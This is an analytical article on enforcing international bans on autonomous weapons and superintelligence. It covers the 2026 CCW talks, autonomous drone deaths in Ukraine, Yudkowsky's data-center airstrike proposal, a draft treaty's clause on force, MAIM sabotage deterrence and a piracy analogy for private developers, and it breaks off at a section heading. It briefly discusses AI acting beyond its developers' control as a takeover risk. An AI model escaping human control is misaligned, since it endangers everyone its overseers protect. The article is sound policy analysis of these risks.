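# Enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons across borders: proposals to treat their development as a ground for war or as piracy

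## What the proposals would forbid, and where the law on autonomous weapons stands

Arms control treaties forbid their members to make, keep or use certain weapons, but most are vague about what happens when somebody does so anyway. Military AI raises the same problem. If states agreed to ban a certain kind of system, what could they do to a government that built it anyway, or to a company that built it in a country whose government ignored the violation?

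The usual tools for enforcing a ban across borders are inspections, protests and economic sanctions. Some writers on AI think these would not be enough. They consider certain AI development so dangerous that states should be ready to stop it by force, on foreign soil if necessary, and they think a private developer should lose the protection of the country it works in, as a pirate does. The detailed proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Autonomous weapons come up only in brief remarks, or when someone extends the argument from superintelligence to them. Diplomats, however, have spent far longer on autonomous weapons than on superintelligence, and they already have a forum, a draft definition and deaths to debate.

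### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets based on sensor data without a further human decision. The person may have specified what kind of target to look for, but the sensor data determines which truck or soldier the weapon hits and when. A drone doesn't meet this definition if its pilot watches a video feed and decides when to strike, no matter how much software helps it fly.

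Read literally, the definition covers some fairly old weapons. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since around 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone pulling a trigger, because a fast missile leaves a sailor almost no time to decide. The crew can switch its automatic mode on and off. A gun that defends one ship against missiles is hardly what people mean by a killer robot. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations counts an even older weapon, the anti-personnel mine, as autonomous in a sense, since it explodes when someone steps on it.

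In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on its own description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such a system consists of at least one weapon and some further technology, "operating together", and it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, resulting in loss of life. The experts left out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). It is unclear whether the description covers the Phalanx. The gun kills nobody when it shoots down an uncrewed missile, but it could also fire at a crewed aircraft, and the description is based on what a system can do.

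Aurel Sari, in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), finds a bigger gap in the phrase about components "operating together". Earlier drafts spoke of functionally integrated components, which excluded equipment that merely helps. A military weather station may feed data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. Under the looser phrase, Sari argues, a sensor or an analysis program somewhere in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because its output could feed into an attack. The combination of components may also change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance what the weapon consists of. This is a problem for a rule on how armies use such systems, and a much bigger one for a rule on building them, because an engineer may write the analysis program long before anyone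 connects it to a gun.

The proposals for force would punish the development of autonomous weapons. The law treats developing, possessing and using a weapon quite differently. The law of armed conflict deals mostly with use. For instance, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever the weapon. Some treaties also cover earlier stages, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which forbids its members to develop or stockpile chemical weapons as well as to use them. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids use and transfer, but not development or possession. People often cite it as a model for autonomous weapons because states adopted it before anyone had fielded the lasers.

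One existing rule, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, does apply to development. It requires a state developing a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. But the state does the checking itself, and no outside body has to approve the result.

Because the proposals make development the offence, anyone who enforces the ban has to act before the weapon has hurt anybody, using evidence about laboratories and computer code rather than damage from an attack.

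### Grounds for war, and pirates

A *casus belli*, Latin for an occasion of war, is an act that a state declares or treats as a ground for going to war. Under nineteenth-century international law, a government could go to war more or less when it chose. Governments named a *casus belli* to justify the decision to allies and the public, and could also name one in advance as a warning.

The term lost its legal force in two steps. The signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact renounced war as an instrument of national policy in 1928. The UN Charter of 1945 went further and banned the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Since then, no government has been able to give itself a right to attack by announcing what it will regard as a cause of war, because any such right must come from the Charter.

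States still make political declarations about which acts they would treat as grounds for war. In March 1957 Israel told the UN General Assembly that it would regard armed interference with its ships in the Straits of Tiran, the narrow outlet from the Gulf of Aqaba to the Red Sea, as an attack that entitled it to defend itself. Egypt closed the straits to Israeli shipping in May 1967, and Israel went to war on 5 June. The Israeli statement used the UN Charter's language of self-defence, but it served the older purpose of warning the other side which act could lead to war. A declaration that building some AI system is a *casus belli* would also work as a public threat, whether or not anyone could lawfully carry it out.

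Treating someone as a pirate means that any state may seize and punish him, whatever his nationality, because his own state's protection no longer covers what he does. Lawyers used to call the pirate *hostis humani generis*, the enemy of all mankind. A piracy-like offence would extend that treatment from robbery at sea to some other act, such as building a forbidden AI system.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

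States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. The Convention has 128 parties, but each protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026. Decisions require consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

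The parties agreed in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and first met on the subject in 2014. They later passed it to a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name consists of national delegations. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group was to list what an instrument could contain without deciding what kind it would be, including whether it would be binding. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly urged the parties to finish the list "with a view to future negotiations".

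The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The elements include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the area, duration and types of target of an operation, and a means of switching the weapon off where feasible. They also include precautions against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, and a statement that responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the experts had only restated general principles of humanitarian law and had agreed on no prohibitions, 日本時事新聞 reports. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest.

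The parties arrived at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with a list of elements but no agreement on what to do with it. A large majority wanted negotiations. In October the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority, had called on the CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This support matters little because the CCW parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia are among those who object.

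The proposals differed widely on what kind of text to draft and by when. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. A third proposal gave the experts until 2028 to draft a protocol.

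Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after a night of talks, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

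Their decision is in the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. The experts are to meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and then report to the parties' meeting in 2028. The report must recommend what legal nature the instrument should have and whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision does not use the verb "negotiate". The document does not record who objected to what, but Løvold attributes the omission to Russia.

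Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss view has some merit, since the experts' last task was to list elements and the new one is to write the text. But any binding protocol would still need the consent of every party in 2028, including the objectors, and would then bind only the states that ratified it. It might not mention development. The conference added one full-time post to the Convention's support unit to handle the extra work, and put the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700. The CCW has no inspectorate, and no one in Geneva was close to creating one.

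As of the end of 2026, no treaty specifically forbids building autonomous weapons, so a government that bombed a drone factory to enforce a ban would have no such treaty to cite.

### Autonomous weapons that have already killed people

Autonomous weapons came into use in Ukraine while diplomats were still negotiating wording. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes two incidents. In the earlier one, about two years before his article of November 2026, ten autonomous drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. He thinks this was probably the first time such weapons had killed anyone. This is uncertain because a UN panel reported in 2021 that drones capable of attacking without a data link had been active in Libya in 2020, though the panel did not establish that they had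 killed anyone.

For Bakhmut he quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If that is accurate, the case clearly fits the definition, because the machines chose whom to hit within an area that people had selected. But as a manufacturer, Kokhanovskyy has an interest in making his drones sound deadly.

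The other incident took place in July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians. It looked like a small model airplane. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. Forensic analysis found no link to a human operator, and the drone steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip.

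It is unclear whether the weapon in this second case counts as autonomous under the experts' wording. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators selected a category of target but no particular victim, and asks who intended the three deaths, which is a fair question about criminal responsibility. But the drone did not select those three people either. It seems to have crashed on the way to a target its operators had set it to destroy. If they had chosen those particular tanks and the time of the attack, the wording might exclude the drone, and the case would be one of a self-steering bomb that missed its target.

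Either way, the deaths raise some doubts about the Geneva text. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, only what they did before launch can count as human control. He also criticizes the experts' report for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. He proposes a binding treaty that would hold states responsible for fielding unpredictable weapons and companies liable for building them. Such liability falls far short of treating a company as a pirate, and he does not suggest using force against anyone.

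### How superintelligence differs

A ban on superintelligence would differ from a ban on autonomous weapons most clearly in when the harm can begin. An autonomous weapon does harm when somebody uses it, so a state that opposes such weapons can wait and respond to an attack. People who want to forbid superintelligence mostly fear that its makers would lose control of it. On that view, the harm could begin in the laboratory without any hostile intent, and a rule about use would come too late. This is why the proposals punish development, a choice that follows directly from the fear of superintelligence if one shares it. Punishing the development of weapons needs a further argument, such as that armies will not hold back a weapon they already own.

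The evidence differs too. Investigators can examine the wreckage of autonomous weapons, but superintelligence does not exist yet, so a government that went to war over it would be relying on forecasts of how such a system would behave.

An enforcer would also have to detect violations. The Zaporizhzhia drone was the size of a toy and ran on a chip that anyone could buy. Developers train the most capable AI systems in large data centers full of specialized chips, so enforcers of a ban on superintelligence would, at least for now, have fewer and larger sites to watch. Those sites mostly belong to private companies with civilian customers. A drone maker in wartime usually has government backing, so comparing it to a pirate is rather strained.

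The two debates still often share arguments, and they involve some of the same people. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, told Løvold's readers that the conference had produced "an empty agreement". The Red Cross also regretted the outcome, and pointed to signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users, which is the central worry about superintelligence too. Enforcing either ban would mean dealing with software that is easy to hide and has innocent uses, and with governments that suspect their rivals of cheating. Somebody would also have to decide whether a violation had occurred.

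Both bans would also have to deal with states that never join and so never break a promise. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents believe, one state outside the ban is enough to endanger everyone, including itself. A state that keeps autonomous drones gains an advantage over its neighbours and may kill a great many of their people, but the rest of the world can still respond afterwards. An argument for force that relies on the world having no chance to respond later therefore does not apply to drones.

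## The case for using force against states that build forbidden AI

People who want force available to stop superintelligence think the world would get no second chance if a mistake were made in building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that with superhuman AI "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". He expects a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone on Earth, whichever country builds it.

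If so, a ban that binds only the states that accept it will fail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make anyone else stop, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries," they write.

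So the threat of force has to apply to countries that refuse to join, whose leaders may believe that superintelligence would make them rich and powerful. Sanctions might change their minds, but perhaps not in time. Scher and colleagues want to keep military action as a last resort against people who mistake a recklessly built superintelligence for something beneficial.

The case for force is hard to reject if one accepts its premise, that a foreign data center is about to kill a country's whole population. A government that believed this would do more than protest. It is harder to say how sure the government would have to be. Yudkowsky calls the death of everyone "the obvious thing that would happen". Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and report that many experts put the chance at around that level.

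But the 10 percent is an estimate for AI development as a whole. The risk from any one data center is smaller, perhaps far smaller, and an airstrike might only delay its owner. Someone who accepts the 10 percent estimate, unlike someone as confident as Yudkowsky, therefore has to weigh the benefit of a strike against the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a strike cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and raised the chance of nuclear war by a full point. Whether the strike was worthwhile would depend on how much worse extinction is than a nuclear war with survivors, and people disagree enormously about that.

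### Yudkowsky's "rogue datacenter"

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that appeared the same day, 29 March 2023. It asked AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He did not sign it because he thought it asked for far too little.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations in which developers build a model from data. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as developers found more efficient training methods. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He was tempted to exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology, but would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

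He argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he thought allied nuclear countries should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

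Some of the press took this as a call for nuclear threats. According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". He rejected such readings in an addendum to the TIME piece two days after it came out. He meant a preemptive strike on the data center with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it threatened to use nuclear weapons. He was willing to risk the other side starting a nuclear exchange, but he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

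The original article supports him, since the only attack in it is an airstrike on a data center. But the VICE headline is more accurate than the summary under it. Yudkowsky did rank nuclear war as a lesser danger than superintelligence, which follows if superintelligence would kill everyone and a nuclear war would leave survivors.

Yudkowsky also argues in the addendum that states should announce in advance what would make them use force. Suppose the United States, Britain and China all believed that large training runs endangered humanity, and Russia began to build a GPU cluster while vowing to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If Russia expected the allies to back down but they meant to strike, the two sides could end up in a war that a plain warning would have prevented. He adds that the warning would be just as important if the allies were wrong about the danger, because Russia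 would still need to know what they would do.

This is a good argument for announcing a threat that a government already intends to carry out, but not for forming that intention. Yudkowsky also blames both world wars on a lack of clarity, which is doubtful for the second. Britain publicly promised in March 1939 to support Poland if Germany attacked it, and Germany invaded that September anyway.

Critics accused him of advocating violence. He replied that all law ultimately rests on force, and that a treaty with any effect may mean "sanctions that will starve families, or a shooting war". He would rather admit this harm so that opponents can argue it is too great. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. People ordinarily call it violence when a gunman shoots a city councillor over a zoning rule, but not when a police officer uses force to enforce a law.

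The distinction supports Yudkowsky's case less well abroad, because a treaty gives its members no legal authority over a country that never signed. He concedes that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that declaring an intent to strike a country outside the treaty would be "extraordinary". He cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He considers a plan that needs every country to sign voluntarily even worse, because it would be impossible, though he did not expect governments to adopt his own plan either.

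### Article XII of the draft agreement

Yudkowsky gave enforcement a few sentences. Scher and colleagues devote a whole treaty article to it, with conditions attached.

Their draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to use a monitored facility to house any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research that would make general AI more capable. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

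Article XII covers Protective Actions, the drafters' term for sabotage, seizure or strikes that stop forbidden AI development. It justifies them on the grounds that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth would threaten every party, that states have a right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". Pre-emptive force usually means force against an attack that is about to happen. Destroying a half-built data center would in many cases be preventive, meaning force against a danger that may arise later, such as a rival's future weapon. Preventive force has much weaker legal standing.

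Article XII lets a party act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to do so. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The article does not define credible evidence, and the party does not need a Council vote before acting. The article also covers non-parties, although a state cannot breach an agreement it never joined, so in practice the coalition would hold outsiders to its own rules.

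An enforcer would often struggle to prove that a data center was "aimed at" superintelligence rather than a better commercial chatbot. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by counting any unauthorized AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Under that rule, the enforcer would only need evidence about the size of a training run, which is much easier to get than evidence about motives. But a company with purely commercial plans could then expose its country to an airstrike.

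Protective Actions are a last resort, so parties should first try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XI separately lets one party complain about another. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can also decide by consensus to call an inspection, and the host country must then open the site within 24 hours.

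Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before striking. They admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The draft also waives the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could cover most cases, because the drafters justify early action by how fast the danger could develop, and a government that wanted to strike quickly could easily describe its case as time-sensitive.

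The permitted actions include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, interdicting or seizing chip clusters, using military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physically disabling facilities that directly enable the work. Parties must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker wide discretion.

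All these measures target machines and buildings. They suit a large data center, but a breach of the research rules might not involve a facility that could be bombed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on alternative approaches to AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Their draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find such researchers.

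The draft forbids a party from using a Protective Action as a pretext to take territory, change a government, extract resources or pursue broader military objectives. It bans annexation and permanent occupation but does not expressly ban temporary occupation, which an attacker might want if it had to search for hidden chips.

When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a Protective Action Statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, sets the conditions for ending the operation and commits the attacker to stop once those conditions are met. This is one of the better ideas in the draft. A government under attack usually has to guess whether the attacker wants to destroy one building or overthrow the regime. A specific public commitment would give it some reason to believe the attack was limited, and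 it would also know what it could do to end the attack.

The use of force must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips or other assets, or the attacker concludes that the threat has passed.

Parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. An action that meets the requirements would not count as aggression or justify the use of force. So if the United States struck a Chinese data center, China would already have agreed not to strike back, provided the strike met the requirements. China would probably argue that it did not. A non-party has made no such promise and can retaliate freely as far as the agreement is concerned. The drafters list states outside the agreement among the main threats to it.

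After a state uses force, the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council may call for sanctions on the attacker or require it to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware. At first, the Council would consist of only the United States and China. Inspections need consensus, and if reviews did too, either country could block a finding against itself. The companion draft has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and most of its decisions need only a majority. A great power could therefore be outvoted, though it may be unwilling to join on those terms.

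The companion draft also limits withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, remove its chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. In a note, the drafters justify these terms by arguing that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also state that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

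#### Why the drafters put the threat in writing

Scher and colleagues point out in their notes that arms control agreements often leave the possibility of force unspoken. They spell it out because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what will happen. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in TIME. Scher and colleagues add that an explicit clause also lets them restrict the use of force, which they do by banning annexation and requiring a published statement.

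Proponents cite a few precedents for the clause, including the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states use force against weapons programs, but they don't show that a written clause would have made those states more careful. A government looking for an excuse to attack a rival might welcome a clause that authorizes it to act first and face review later.

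The more basic obstacle is political. The drafters themselves say that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, does not need an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Delaney's summary of their view, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival develops superintelligence on its own, and will therefore stop the rival by force.

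The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in reply. Under MAIM, rivals wreck a project before its owner can benefit from it, so there is no point in starting one. A nuclear deterrent instead threatens punishment after an attack. Losing a data center is a far smaller penalty than losing a city, which makes MAIM's threat easier to believe, but the sabotage is useless if it comes too late.

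The theory also differs from Yudkowsky's argument in not requiring political leaders to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. A rival that lost control of its system would endanger everybody, while one that kept control could dominate everybody else. A government that takes only the second danger seriously still has a motive for sabotage. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a short restatement of the argument, points to "superweapons", technical advances that could call nuclear deterrence into question. It concedes that undermining mutual assured destruction would be difficult.

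Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of measures. The lowest rung is espionage, by which a state finds out how far its rival has got. The next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling or power supply, come next, followed by physical strikes on the data center itself. In the worst case the conflict could spread beyond AI facilities. A state has good reasons to begin near the bottom, where it has less to lose and can deny responsibility. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends the theory, military cyber units already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

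Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. This is plausible for the lower rungs of its escalation ladder but still a prediction for the upper ones. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of its conflict with the United States, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

MAIM also differs from a ban in that it targets a unilateral bid for dominance, so an international project, or one that rivals could inspect, might not provoke sabotage. The United States is as much a potential target as an enforcer. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* warns against an American "AI Manhattan Project" because rivals would sabotage it, and notes that its data centers would be easy to find and hit.

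The closest this literature comes to declaring a ground for war is a sentence in AI Frontiers: "Pursuing ASI dominance can be considered an act of war." It was written in response to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who object that threatening to sabotage a rival's project is "unilateral and coercive". Defenders of the threat reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening sabotage helps preserve a balance of power.

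The reply is only partly convincing, because a threat can be both coercive and defensive. It also depends on the enforcer being able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project. From abroad, a company training a larger model to sell to customers may look much the same as a government seeking world domination, and a suspicious rival may act before finding out which it is. Article XII at least offers a complaints procedure and a numerical limit on training, whereas under MAIM each state relies on its own intelligence and its own judgment of when a project has gone too far.

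| Scheme | Who may act | Against whom | On what evidence | With what means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME | States allied behind a moratorium | Countries that build a forbidden GPU cluster, including non-signatories with nuclear weapons | Intelligence that a cluster is under construction | Conventional airstrike, at some risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Article XII, by Scher and colleagues | Any party, without a prior vote | Any state or other actor, party or not | "Credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence | Sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies; then cyber operations, seizure or military strikes |
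| MAIM, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Any rival state with the ability | A state that makes a unilateral bid for dominance through AI | The rival's own intelligence, with no agreed standard | Espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers |

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

As written, none of the three schemes would justify bombing a factory for making autonomous drones. Yudkowsky's article in TIME does not mention autonomous weapons. He proposes a moratorium on large training runs with no exemption for militaries, so an army's AI would be a target because of the size of its training run, whatever the army wanted it for.

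The draft agreement leaves room for autonomous weapons. Article VIII permits and encourages application-specific AI that does not advance general cognitive abilities, and its examples include "robotics for specific tasks". Software that steers a drone towards a truck fits that description, although the drafters were probably thinking of warehouse robots. Training a small image-recognition model to run on a drone would normally take far fewer than 10²² operations, so it would not need anyone's approval. Since Article XII strictly limits Protective Actions to the prevention of superintelligence, a party that used them against a drone program would itself break the agreement. A military system built around a very large general model could still be forbidden, but because of the model and not because of its military use.

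MAIM would be easier to extend because its logic depends on one state gaining a decisive advantage over another, and technologies other than superintelligence could conceivably provide that. If a country were close to fielding underwater drones that could reliably find and sink its rival's nuclear missile submarines, the rival would have much the same motive for sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not argue for force against autonomous weapons as such, and the drones in Ukraine do not threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent in this way.

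Direct proposals to treat a state's military AI as a ground for force are hard to find. The nearest is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, beneath Clare (2022), *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. Clare estimates a 1 to 2 percent chance that great-power war will lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) before 2100. Nearly all of the risk in the model comes from future military technologies.

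On 22 February 2022, a reader who goes by Shimmy Shai responded that the world needs a stronger international order to limit potentially destructive military technology. Shai noted how much pressure other countries have put on Iran and North Korea over nuclear weapons, and asked whether "countries pursuing AI for clearly military aims" should be treated the same way. In another comment that day, Shai suggested regulating military technology as a broad class, starting with nuclear weapons.

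Shai's comment is a question, and it does not mention war. In early 2022, "pressure" on Iran and North Korea mostly meant sanctions and diplomacy, although Iran had also suffered sabotage. Israel and the United States carried out their large airstrikes on Iran three years later, so someone who reads the comment now may see a call for bombing that Shai did not make. The comment also does not single out autonomous weapons, since AI for "clearly military aims" could include software that schedules truck repairs.

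Another weakness in the comparison is that no state has made a commitment about military AI like those Iran and North Korea made about nuclear weapons. Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and North Korea made the same promise before it withdrew, so other governments could accuse both of breaking a commitment.

Clare's estimates give another reason not to go beyond pressure to war. He puts the chance that states deploy dangerous new military technologies, once developed, at 5 to 30 percent without a great-power war and 30 to 70 percent with one. If these estimates are roughly right, a great-power war fought to prevent the deployment of such weapons would make it more likely.

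Someone who wanted to use force against autonomous weapons would therefore need a separate argument, perhaps that cheap autonomous drones could become weapons of mass murder and that early action would prevent more deaths than it caused. That argument is not absurd, but its proponents would have to weigh the deaths from using force against the deaths prevented, whereas Yudkowsky can weigh the deaths in almost any war against the death of everyone. They would also have to show that an incomplete ban is worthless, even though there would be fewer autonomous drones to kill people if half the world's armies gave them up.

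It is also unclear who would enforce a ban. Scher and colleagues can at least imagine the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, imposing a halt on everyone else. But the United States and Russia oppose even binding rules on autonomous weapons. Austria wants such rules, but it would not bomb a drone factory in the United States to enforce them. Russia and Ukraine attack each other's drone factories, but they do so to win a war, and both want more of these weapons themselves.

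## The case for treating private developers like pirates

Governments sign arms treaties, so a treaty reaches companies, armed groups and other private parties only through national governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its nationals abroad, to do what the treaty forbids states to do. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2003) reports that only a minority of states had passed such laws ten years after the Convention opened for signature.

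Even if every state passed these laws, some offenders could still escape prosecution. Suppose a chemist makes nerve gas in a country whose government ignores it, then takes a holiday in a country that enforces the ban. Neither the chemical weapons treaty nor the 1972 biological weapons treaty requires the second country to be able to try a foreigner for what he did elsewhere, and neither has rules on extradition.

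The gap matters more for AI, because private companies build most of it. Oscar Pearce makes this point about a possible treaty against dangerous AI in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025). A cap on computing power would have to bind companies and individual researchers, so he thinks its designers should look beyond the agencies that check whether governments keep their arms control promises. The problem is smaller so far for autonomous weapons, since armies and their suppliers make most of them. But a competent armed group could probably assemble something like the Zaporizhzhia drone in a workshop, and threatening to bomb the host country is a clumsy way to stop a workshop its government may not know about.

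International law has long allowed every state to punish pirates, who are private criminals outside any government's control. Extending this rule to developers could mean two things. In a mild version, any state's courts may try someone who built a forbidden system, whatever his nationality and wherever he worked, as long as the police can lawfully take him into custody. In a strong version, any state may use force to stop him, wherever he is. A navy can do both at sea by capturing pirates and taking them home for trial, but on land, trying a developer is very different from attacking him.

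### The law of piracy

The modern rules are in Articles 100 to 107 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982. Article 101, reproduced in the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS*, defines piracy as "any illegal acts of violence or detention, or any act of depredation" (plunder) that the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft commit for private ends. On the high seas, the target must be another ship or aircraft, or the people or property on board. In a place outside any state's jurisdiction, the target can be any person or property. The definition also covers knowingly helping to operate a pirate ship, and inciting or intentionally facilitating piracy.

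Under Article 105, every state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people on board and try them in its own courts. This is universal jurisdiction, the right of any state's courts to try an offence with no link to that state. Article 110 lets a warship stop and board a ship it has reason to suspect of piracy.

The Convention also restricts states that pursue pirates. Only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked government vessels may make a seizure, according to the port association IAPH's summary of Article 107. Under Article 106, a state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds is liable to the ship's flag state. A pirate ship may keep its nationality. Pirates therefore have more legal protection than the phrase *hostis humani generis* suggests, and navies are supposed to arrest them rather than sink their ships on sight.

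Whether an attack on a ship counts as piracy depends partly on where it happens. Any navy may seize robbers who board a tanker 50 miles from the coast. Five miles from the coast, they are in the coastal state's territorial sea, so the crime is armed robbery against a ship and that state normally deals with it. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a society of international lawyers, has considered whether the definition of piracy is too narrow even for violence at sea. Widening it would mean amending the Convention.

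### A drone workshop and an AI company

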